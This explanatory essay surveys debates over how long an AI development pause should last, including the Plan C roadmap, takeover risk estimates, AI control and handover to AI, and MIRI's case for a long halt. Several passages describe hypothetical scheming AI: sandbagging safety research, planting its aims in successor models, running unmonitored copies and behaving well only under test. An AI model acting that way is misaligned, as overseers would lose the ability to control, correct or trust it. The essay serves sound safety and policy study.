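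Greenblatt starts from the time that each level of political will would allow, then asks how best to use it, so none of these lengths is an estimate of how long alignment takes. Under Plan C, the company uses its few months to reach a handover quickly, even if the result is rough. Under Plan D, the team has a little computing power to get safety research out of the company's AI and prepare for a plausibly safe handover. Under Plan E, there is so little to work with that people should concentrate on building political will.

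Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover, meaning that misaligned AI seizes control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultant's guide to *AI 2040*, reports his later estimates of about 20% for Plan C and 45% for Plan D, though *AI 2040* defines the plans a little differently. The estimates also depend on how well people carry out a plan. *AI 2040* gives estimates of takeover risk under Plan A that range from 19% to 30%, well above Greenblatt's 7% from the year before.

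Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, even though he considers Plan A much safer. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt and four of his co-authors later put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, Plan C at 10–20% and Plan D at 25–50%. These odds help explain his view, since work that is useful only under an international deal would probably be wasted.

### A roadmap for a company with a short lead

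Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, worked out Plan C in more detail in an alignment roadmap published with the scenario in 2026. They call it a very rough draft. It covers a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of AI takeover. The leaders still want to win, and would go ahead at considerable risk rather than fall behind. Much of the roadmap would also suit a US government that was willing to regulate its own companies but not to lose to China or sabotage Chinese projects.

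The company first prepares, until AI either triples the speed of human labour in AI research or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Before then, AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, written by Josh Clymer, gives similar advice to a fictional developer called Magma. Until AI speeds up research about threefold, Magma should raise capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. It should warn others about the risks, get ready to use AI for safety research, and build extremely strong security.

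Some companies may already be near the end of this stage. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure measures overall progress, and the labour behind it has probably sped up more.

In the next stage, the company uses its AI heavily for safety work while assuming it might be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing other aims). The company relies on AI control, as regulators do in the early years of Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that an AI would plant its own aims in the next model, since the company will be using AI to write much of the code and training data. They worry next that it would do safety research badly on purpose. An AI could do both more easily if it ran unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers, so preventing this is a priority.

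The company also uses AI to try to gain more time. For example, AI could help design equipment for verifying an international agreement, or run demonstrations that persuade governments of the danger. If this worked, the company might get the years available under Plan A or B instead of only the time its own lead provides.

The pause then starts when the company has AI with just enough general capability that a handover could work. After some narrow improvements, this AI could automate both AI research and safety research, but the company doesn't yet know whether it is aligned. Nobody knows how much AI research would have sped up by then. Larsen's 80% range is a factor of 5 to 100.

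A scheming AI would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so researchers have to deal with scheming before they can learn much from ordinary tests. Because a scheming AI would also try to avoid being studied, they look for AI systems with similar faults, or create them on purpose, and see which training methods remove the faults. A method that works on these systems might still fail on a real schemer.

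If researchers become fairly confident that the AI isn't scheming, they can test its judgement. This is hard because the AI will have to make strategic decisions and do conceptual research that people can't easily check. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing it on problems whose answers people know but the AI does not. Researchers could give an AI only the knowledge available in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. They could also see whether it rediscovers unpublished safety research. Or they could ask it to design a rocket without trial runs, then build and launch the rocket to see whether it works. They would train the AI on some kinds of test and hold back others, to find out whether its judgement had improved in general.

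After the handover, the AI systems align their successors and deal with the company's competitors. If they found a way to align superintelligence that required few extra resources, they could share it with everyone. If the method required many, competitors in a hurry would probably ignore it, and the AI systems would have to stay ahead of them, help governments restrain them, or sabotage their projects. All of this takes time, so the company can't use up its whole lead during the pause.

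Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to be this careful. They think companies will probably go past the level where they should pause, because they want more capable AI, and then put off the handover because it sounds frightening. People would remain formally in charge until events moved too fast for them to follow. The AI systems would then make the decisions anyway, without anyone having prepared them to do so.

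### Why the pause comes late

A company with a nine-month lead can choose when to pause. Greenblatt and Larsen would usually wait until AI is more capable than when it first becomes useful for research, because better AI gets more research done in the same month.

Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than AI research in general, because safety work is less well understood and its results are harder to check. He supposes that if AI research goes *r* times faster, safety research goes about *r*<sup>0.6</sup> times faster.

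| Speed-up of AI research | Speed-up of safety research | Safety research done in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | about 2 months |
| 15 | 5.1 | about 5 months |
| 25 | 6.9 | about 7 months |
| 100 | 15.8 | about 16 months |

The figures in the last two rows may be too high, because he expects safety research to fall somewhat further behind once the speed-up passes 15. Even so, a month under the conditions in the bottom row produces several times as much research as a month under those in the top row.

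Greenblatt's rule also makes *AI 2027* look more optimistic. The three months that OpenBrain's researchers spend with Safer-1 equal five years of research if safety work speeds up as much as everything else. Under Greenblatt's rule, safety research would go only about six times faster, so the three months would equal a year and a half.

A late pause also lets researchers study the same AI they are considering trusting. Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S partly for this reason.

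The argument depends on AI control working until the pause. If control fails, a scheming AI could sabotage the research or corrupt the next model before the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some of this risk in return for more research later, but they would pause earlier if control were clearly failing. A company with an unusually large lead could also pause early and then pause again at the level needed for handover.

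They would also slow down earlier if China were making progress mainly by stealing American models and methods. An American slowdown would then slow China as well, so the US would keep almost all of its lead. American companies could slow to the pace China could manage without anything new to steal.

Waiting longer than the roadmap recommends could make sense if better AI would get more safety research done. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt it would, because people still have to understand the research well enough to be sure it is right, and a more capable AI would spend much of its time waiting for them. It would also be more dangerous to train, since it might become misaligned during training and be too capable to control. Greenblatt and Larsen would continue past the recommended capability level if they had a reliable way to prevent scheming in stronger systems, or if they needed a particular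 capability for some plan other than handover.

### An illustration with nine months

Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor and wants to follow the roadmap. Greenblatt and Larsen don't divide up the months, so the numbers here are illustrative.

| Use of the lead | Months |
|---|---|
| Slower progress before the pause, while control catches up | 1 |
| Pause: looking for scheming and testing ways to remove it | 3 |
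| Pause: testing and improving the AI's judgement | 2 |
| Pause: final tests and the decision to hand over | 1 |
| Time left for the AI systems after the handover | 2 |
| Total | 9 |

The pause lasts six months. If AI research was going 25 times faster, the pause would allow about three and a half years' worth of safety research under Greenblatt's rule. Across Larsen's range of 5 to 100 times faster, it would allow between 16 months' and eight years' worth.

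The two months at the end are double the roughly one month that Greenblatt thinks would probably be enough. A company would want some margin because it can only estimate how far ahead it is. It would have to keep adjusting the plan during the pause. Signs of scheming would be a reason to extend the pause, and news of a competitor's progress would be a reason to end it sooner.

A small error in estimating the lead could greatly shorten the pause. If the competitor were really six months behind instead of nine, and the company kept the same three months for the other work, the pause would shrink from six months to three. A three-month lead would leave no time for a pause.

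The shortest leads the roadmap covers therefore look too short for its own method. In Redwood Research's essay on handover, Greenblatt writes that people would need at least a few months to work out how to make a handover safe. Adding a month for after the handover brings the minimum to about four months. If the top companies are at most two months apart, as the AI Futures Project found, a company acting alone would not have enough time. It would need the government to hold back its American competitors, as in *AI 2027*.

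### Handing over to AI that is good enough

A few months would almost certainly not be enough to solve alignment for superintelligence. Greenblatt hopes people will instead need to make only one generation of AI trustworthy enough to do a better job of aligning the next.

He calls the condition for this a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in the basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without causing a catastrophe in the meantime. The first systems could have some faults, because each generation would improve on the last. They would remain corrigible, and people would still make the long-term decisions, such as how to govern the world.

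A short plan is a bet that each generation of AI will be better aligned than the last. Suppose one number could measure how badly aligned an AI is. If each generation removed 30% of the faults in the one before, only about a sixth of the original faults would remain after five generations. If each generation instead added 20%, because more capable AI was harder to align, the faults of the same first AI would grow to two and a half times their original level. Real faults don't add up so neatly, and a single bad one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

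Greenblatt thinks a reasonable target is for the first systems to match the best human safety experts in research ability and judgement. The systems would also have to stay aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of work. He guesses that most of the difficulty is getting AI to match the experts safely for even a month or so. Systems that could safely do several years of work might then extend this to decades themselves.

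Greenblatt expects matching the experts to be enough of a safeguard, even though they disagree with one another about AI risk, sometimes completely. He thinks that experiments could settle many of the disagreements and that there would be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once.

He would also hand over to the weakest AI that could do the job. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme, and people can check more of their work. People are also more likely to regain control if something goes wrong, although he doesn't put much hope in that.

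A stronger AI would work faster, but according to Redwood Research's essay, this would save little time. Suppose the first task after the handover would take people 20 months. An AI working 20 times faster would finish in a month, and one working 500 times faster would finish in about a day. If preparing the handover had taken people three months, choosing the faster AI would only reduce the total from four months to about three, and it would mean trusting a much more dangerous system. The weaker AI could also decide whether to build a stronger one, with far more time to think about it than its developers had.

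### How the bet could fail

The most direct way this could go wrong is if the first trusted AI is scheming. It would then work on making its successors loyal to itself, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and every later generation would make things worse for humans. In his argument about good-enough AI, Greenblatt mostly sets this problem aside and assumes that other work has solved it, though he accepts that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. The rest of his argument gives almost no support to a short plan that hasn't solved scheming.

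An honest AI could also be bad at safety research. Developers can train AI to write code because they can see whether the code runs, but some safety questions are more like philosophy, where a bad argument can sound convincing for a long time. An AI might learn to produce research that pleases people rather than research that is right. In a discussion of *AI 2040* started by the AI Futures Project, one of the scenario's authors agreed that AI may not become philosophically competent by default and that making it so may be very difficult. Plan A gives many people years to work on this with roughly human-level AI, while Plan C allows a few months.

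If the first systems were poor at alignment research, they would need longer to improve, and competitors might not allow them the time. Greenblatt describes a kind of tax, the extra work AI systems have to do after each advance in capability to make sure they are still aligned and wise enough. This might take almost no work, or ten times as much as the advance itself. He expects the tax to fall eventually as AI labour becomes abundant. If it was high at the start, the systems might have to choose between losing their lead and building successors they were unsure about. They could also try to gain time, for instance by helping governments reach an agreement.

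It might also be impossible to tell how well the alignment work was going. Redwood Research expects that people and AI systems could both misdirect their effort, because they would have no good measure of how much more work was needed. A company could spend four months of a six-month pause improving its AI's judgement and find out too late, or never, that scheming was the bigger problem.

Capabilities might also arrive in an inconvenient order. Handover may require an AI that learns from a few examples as well as a top expert does. An AI with that ability, trained on far more material than any person could read in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. AI would then never be both good enough to trust and weak enough to be fairly safe, and people would have to hand over to a much stronger system than Greenblatt recommends.

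Greenblatt is confident that something like the basin exists, but not that it is easy to reach. If the handover begins well, he gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. That estimate excludes the risk that the handover begins badly, which seems to be most of the danger in rushing it. He says that rushing would be extremely risky and that more time would be much better.

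A company that concluded it couldn't hand over safely could stop making its AI more capable, let competitors overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that they might use. This would also show governments that it was serious about its warnings. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost never agree to it, and competitors might use the research badly or not at all. Clymer's plan also includes self-destruction and a long coordinated pause among the outcomes that Magma might aim for. Copying human minds into computers is another possible way out, but it would probably take years, which a company following Plan C doesn't have.

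### How dangerous the short plans are

The roadmap is a plan for doing as well as possible in a bad situation. Greenblatt and Larsen write that AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. They expect the company would sometimes have to go ahead with little idea of how large the risk was. It might repeatedly catch its AI misbehaving, fail to convince the government, and keep using systems that were probably scheming.

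*AI 2040* includes a short story about Plan C in which the pause collapses before the work is finished. The leading American company stops just before AI research is fully automated, but its competitors begin to catch up and China gets closer. The companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still comfortably outpace China, and then they start again. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* calls the result better than racing but "still a bad plan", because the safety teams are too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

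Lifland compared how the plans might turn out if governments or companies tried them starting in early 2029. He measures the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world, which includes ordinary progress as well as any deliberate delay. Plan B here means sabotaging Chinese AI projects to gain time, either through cyberattacks alone or with physical attacks. Plan C+ uses domestic regulation instead.

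| Plan | Time to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: international agreement | about 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% |

In the table, longer plans have a higher chance of avoiding takeover, but the chance doesn't rise in proportion to the added time. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its chance is 15 percentage points higher. Plan B lasts at least ten months longer than Plan C, and its chance is only 10 points higher. Part of the benefit of Plan C must therefore come from how the company uses its time. Under Plan D, developers might spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety, and Lifland expects only about 200 researcher-years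 of safety work in total, compared with a million under Plan A.

Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact numbers, so the differences between neighbouring rows aren't very reliable. He is more confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

A lead of two or three years would allow a much longer pause than a company could manage alone, but how a government got that lead would matter. *AI 2040* expresses mixed feelings about Plan B because sabotage could lead to war. It also warns that a government might carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown. In the 2025 version of the plan, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work. If it got that time without attacking anyone, Lifland's figure for sabotage might be too pessimistic.

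Researchers disagree most about the shortest plan worth attempting. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover under Plan C at 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, so the roadmap's warning fits Larsen's view much better than Greenblatt's own. Hamamoto reports the estimates without the reasoning behind them. The roadmap leaves plenty of room for this disagreement because nobody has yet been able to test whether the first AI that people trust would make its successors better or worse aligned.

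## Lengths that company leaders and researchers have named

Company leaders and researchers who call for a slowdown in essays, letters and interviews usually don't have to decide what each stage is for, as people who write detailed plans do. Many don't say how long the slowdown should last.

### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment.

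That figure measures the delay, and the slowdown needed to produce it could last much longer. At half the usual pace, developers would need two to four years to delay dangerous capabilities by one or two years. At three quarters of the usual pace, they would need four to eight years. Amodei says progress should still seem fast, so he may mean a slowdown closer to the longer periods.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now: AI has improved much faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that is the kind of capability he calls critical, an extra year or two would extend those 6 to 12 months to between 18 months and three years.

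In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the Anthropic co-founder says he would use a slowdown to run AI companies more carefully and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

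This is a good reason to think extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, but it doesn't explain why Amodei chose a year or two. He doesn't claim that long would be enough to solve alignment, and the word "even" suggests he would welcome more.

Amodei's most specific proposal would delay AI milestones by much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, with a government agency able to extend the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if developers applied this wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Lifland expects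 would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, and Amodei's other proposals could add to the delay.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-year delay would therefore more than erase that lead unless China slowed down too.

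Amodei wants to negotiate with China while using export controls and better security to hold it back. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a formal model of a two-player race in which the trailing country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

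### Asking for time without saying how much

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had already signed an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option of slowing AI down to gain time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but didn't say how much time this would take.

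thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate change of pace. People could sign it without agreeing on when to slow down or whether to do so at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want to be able to slow down, but it is no evidence for any particular length.

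OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports slowing down for a partly different reason. He says society may need time "to harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). If that means repairing vulnerable software and preparing for cyberattacks, the work could take more or less time than alignment. People might also have to repeat it each time AI became more capable.

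Geoffrey Irving would start slowing AI development immediately. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, before he co-founded Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he thought it could take 10 to 20.

Irving thinks the companies' alignment methods might work, but all the evidence for them comes from AI that is still below human level in important respects. He expects AI to change significantly when it becomes better than the people supervising it. As a small example of how training can fail in a new setting, he describes a Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After the researchers trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

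He wants researchers to try a wider range of approaches, including mathematical theory and small experiments designed to imitate the problems of superhuman AI. Some of this work could change how long a slowdown should last. Proof that a popular alignment method had a fundamental flaw, for example, would give governments a stronger reason to wait, and finding a method with good theoretical support might let them end the slowdown sooner.

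Irving mentions "at least a few months", but only for an emergency pause just before a company trains a very dangerous model. During that pause, the company could move staff and computing power to safety work and try safer training methods that are 2 to 10 times slower. He also wants governments to attempt a longer slowdown by treaty, but doesn't say how long it should last. He isn't very worried about what people would lose in a slowdown, because he thinks they would keep finding better uses for existing models even if training stopped for ten years.

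### Spreading one year of progress over five to ten

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a contributor to an online forum proposed setting a pace for AI progress rather than a length for the slowdown. The amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years instead of one. Governments would start as soon as they could and keep to this pace until superintelligence arrived, so they wouldn't have to work out when best to begin or end a pause.

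The length of the slowdown would depend on how much progress remains. If reaching superintelligence required three more years of progress at the 2025 rate, the slowdown would last 15 to 30 years. If AI now improves twice as fast as it did in 2025, three more years at the current pace would equal six at the 2025 rate, and the slowdown would last 30 to 60 years.

The contributor argues for slowing down a lot so that workers have time to retrain, students can better predict which jobs will exist when they graduate, and governments can arrange an income for people who lose their work. None of these reasons shows why the slowdown should last five to ten years rather than three or twenty.

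Such an exact pace would also be hard to enforce. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argues that nobody can measure how far the most advanced AI has progressed. Regulators would then struggle to tell whether developers were moving at a fifth of the 2025 rate or half of it. Critics of the proposal add that choosing the right speed is as difficult as choosing the right time to pause, and that a pause is easier to enforce. One critic would prefer to halt progress until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing AI, then allow another step and halt again. Under that approach, governments would not need to choose a number of years.

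### Fixed lengths and fixed conditions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would use the pause to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts could check. If developers didn't pause quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

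No leading developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium, but the letter did make a pause a subject of public debate. It did not present six months as the time needed to solve alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that a six-month pause would be more useful just before AI becomes dangerous, for much the same reason that Greenblatt and Larsen would pause late.

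The institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. It sets no length for the ban.

Governments and companies can plan around a pause of fixed length and estimate its cost beforehand, and everyone knows when it has ended. But it ends on the chosen date whether or not alignment is solved, and companies could build up a compute overhang while they wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's treaty proposal, says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

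A pause that ends when a fixed condition is met avoids being too long or too short, if people can tell when they have met the condition. Suppose alignment is equally likely to take two years or ten. A five-year pause would be three years too long in the first case and five years too short in the second. A condition that people could judge perfectly would end the pause at the right time in both cases.

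Regulators would make mistakes. Suppose they review the evidence once a year and, in any year before alignment is solved, have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it has been. If alignment takes ten years, they will hold nine reviews before then, and the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 61%. A condition can therefore also end a pause too early, especially if companies can keep asking until someone agrees. Regulators could also continue the ban long after it was needed, because scientists rarely agree completely and an official who refuses permission is unlikely to be blamed for a disaster.

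Some proposals set a length that can be extended. An agency can extend Amodei's minimum waiting period, and governments can extend the pause in *AI 2040*. This seems better than a minimum or a review alone, since the minimum protects against an early mistake and the review protects against an arbitrary end date. Someone must still decide whether the AI is safe, which is difficult.

### What surveys have asked

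No published survey appears to have asked experts or the public how long a pause should last. The closest is a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 American adults, published a few days after the Future of Life Institute's letter. YouGov asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", with no option to choose a longer or shorter period. Forty-one percent strongly supported the pause, 28% somewhat supported it and 13% opposed it. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause because of "profound risks", which probably increased support.

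In an AP-NORC poll from the autumn of 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 American adults from the same autumn, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to develop more slowly, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

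Support for a pause seems to depend on the alternatives in the question. A Quinnipiac University poll let people choose between pausing and slowing down until the safety of powerful AI could be assessed. El Balad's *86% of Americans Support Imposing Independent Safety Standards on AI Companies* reports that 30% chose a pause and 47% a slowdown. In a poll for Politico, the main choice was between pausing and continuing to develop stronger AI. IRTAFAX's *People Want to Slow Down AI Development* reports that between 45% and 51% favoured a pause in each of six Western countries, with more than 2,000 respondents per country. The polls differ in other ways too, but some people who choose a pause over continuing development would probably be satisfied with a slowdown.

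These polls suggest that many voters would accept some delay. They don't show whether voters would still accept it in the fifth year, and the public doesn't know enough to estimate how long alignment will take.

### Interests and political limits

A company that depends on new models for revenue has an obvious reason to prefer a short slowdown. Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A long pause would make the company harder to sell to investors. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Infobae's *Anthropic's CEO Wrote the Same as the Researcher Who Resigned* (2026) notes that he did not commit the company to slowing down alone. Anthropic did later delay a training run on its own.

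The same company could benefit from a long slowdown if it applied to everyone. Competitors would find it harder to catch up, and smaller ones might not be able to afford the legal work that new rules require. Researchers have interests too. A slowdown would give Irving's nonprofit more time for the research he recommends, and organisations that warn about AI would probably remain influential for longer. Workers whose jobs are at risk may want a long delay, while seriously ill people may want almost none. A figure given without reasons deserves less weight when the person giving it would benefit from it, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

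A proposed length can also reflect how far ahead a country is. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of China being two years behind, in which case the right pause seems to be "1.9999 years". If China were four years behind, the same argument would give almost four years, although alignment would be no harder. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formally models developers who must keep risk below a fixed limit and finish before their lead runs out. It similarly finds that, for the simple pauses it considers, the best length is either zero or the whole lead. In one worked example, a 12-month pause fails if it starts too early, because safety research is less productive then and some of the knowledge gained would fade.

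Governments may reject even the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei has named, so his figure doesn't simply reflect what they would accept. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. But politics clearly affects what Amodei asks for, because he cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to pause.

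thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country and company. If he would, his shorter request is mainly a concession to politics. If he wouldn't, it depends on his belief that people can build AI safely without waiting much longer, which thezvi says he has not justified.

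## The case for a halt of decades

MIRI wants an indefinite worldwide halt, lasting until people have solved the critical problems in alignment. Founded in 2000, it began with technical alignment research and turned more towards policy and public communication from 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

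MIRI talks of decades mainly because of what it thinks would happen if alignment failed once. It hasn't added up the research that remains.

### Why mistakes matter more than time

At some level of capability, AI becomes able to overpower people. Developers can notice a failure, correct it and try again below that level, but a misaligned AI above it would stop them. The alignment method therefore has to work on the first system that reaches that level, and developers might not be able to find out whether it works until they build that system.

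Tests on weaker systems may not show beforehand whether a superhuman AI would be aligned. A modern AI's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts up to trillions of numbers inside the model, rather than from rules written by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that no one can say with any certainty how such a model would act in situations unlike its training. Being able to overpower people is one such situation, since no weaker model has had that ability. A model that behaves well because it couldn't get away with anything else may pass the same tests as an aligned one.

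As evidence, MIRI points to failures on easier problems. Users can still trick the most capable models into producing output their developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite attempts to train this out of them. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not that the methods would get worse as AI became more capable, which this step of MIRI's argument requires.

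The last premise is that researchers often agree on a false theory and give it up only when the evidence becomes overwhelming. The book's website argues this in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In alignment, the overwhelming evidence would be a superintelligence that had already taken over. The website says a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve alignment, but that after three hundred years without retries, people would very likely still settle on a wrong answer.

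Suppose a theory of alignment has ten fatal flaws, and experiments on safe systems could reveal eight of them. Fifty more years of research might remove all eight, but the first superintelligence would still go wrong because of the other two. Extra time helps only with flaws that people can find by thinking or by safe experiment. The argument for a very long halt is strongest if there are many such flaws and they are hard to find. If nearly all the fatal flaws show up only in dangerous systems, waiting does little good by itself.

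This is also why Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider slow development safe. *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another answer on the website, says that they can predict where AI development leads but not how it gets there. AI might become dangerous within six months, or the field might stall for six years for lack of an idea that then takes another six years to mature. Either way, they expect AI to keep improving until people can't keep up and a group of AI systems can take what it wants.

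The best reply is that researchers can learn alignment on systems close to the dangerous ones. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that worked on the last one has to generalize only a little. *AI 2040* includes a long pause at top-expert level partly for this reason. thezvi quotes Soares's answer in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back away from modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen.

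Soares concedes that Plan A doesn't look completely fatal, because an especially competent and lucky world might heed the warning signs and switch to Plan S, the shutdown, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. He accepts that studying AI below the dangerous level could show that a method was failing. He doubts that it could show a method would work, and he doubts that governments would stop after years of investment if the results were bad.

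### The comparison with astronomy

The website's example of a false consensus is the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. By its account, most of the world had accepted this by the year 500, and scholars who later considered Copernicus's alternative largely rejected it until Galileo built a telescope and saw moons circling Jupiter.

The real history supports part of this. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and for several decades afterwards most astronomers did not accept that the Earth moved. They were wrong even though they were intelligent and had centuries of observations.

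Jupiter's moons, which Galileo saw in 1610, did not settle whether the Earth moves. Tycho Brahe had already proposed a system in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and the moons were compatible with it. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in the 1720s, when James Bradley explained a small yearly shift in the positions of the stars. Most astronomers had accepted the idea by then, largely because Kepler's and Newton's theories predicted the planets' positions so well. Kepler had derived his laws from Brahe's naked-eye observations. Much of the progress therefore came from thinking harder about existing evidence, and none of it required a disaster.

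Galileo contributed a better telescope. Interpretability might similarly help alignment if it let researchers see an AI's goals before the AI was strong enough to act on them. Unlike astronomers, who could only observe, AI researchers can also run experiments, such as training a thousand versions of a model and changing one thing at a time.

In other ways, alignment is harder than explaining how the planets move. A planet moves the same way whether or not anyone is looking, but a capable misaligned AI may behave differently when it suspects a test. Each new AI also differs from the one before, while astronomers could work out their theories by observing the same planets.

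History also has counterexamples. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, and it worked the first time. The team had taken measurements on smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain one. Those results carried over to the full-size reactor because Fermi had a theory of how a chain reaction changes as a pile grows. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably answer that nobody has a comparable theory of how AI changes as it becomes more capable. So the history of science makes it believable that alignment researchers could agree and be wrong, but it doesn't show how likely that is, or whether a halt should last thirty years or three hundred.

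### Whether AI could do the work sooner

Even if alignment research would take people decades on their own, AI might do it faster. OpenAI had a team, since disbanded, that aimed to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team also works on this. MIRI's governance team accepts that automation might work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but calls relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes."

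The team gives two reasons. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, and building stronger ones to help means taking more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The early systems would also have to be either aligned or safe to use for this work while misaligned. The team thinks each of these is unlikely on its face and that people would struggle to become justifiably confident of either. It outlines these objections only briefly and gives no probabilities. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have described in much more detail how such a plan might succeed, and they also expect it to fail fairly often.

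How much time AI would save depends on how much of the work it could speed up. Suppose aligning superintelligence would take people 40 years, and AI could do 30 years of that work 20 times faster. The other 10 years, which AI couldn't speed up, might include long training runs and the time people need to understand and argue about the results. With AI help, the 30 years would shrink to 1.5, and the whole job would take 11.5 years. If only two years of the work couldn't be sped up, the other 38 would shrink to 1.9, and the total would be just under four years.

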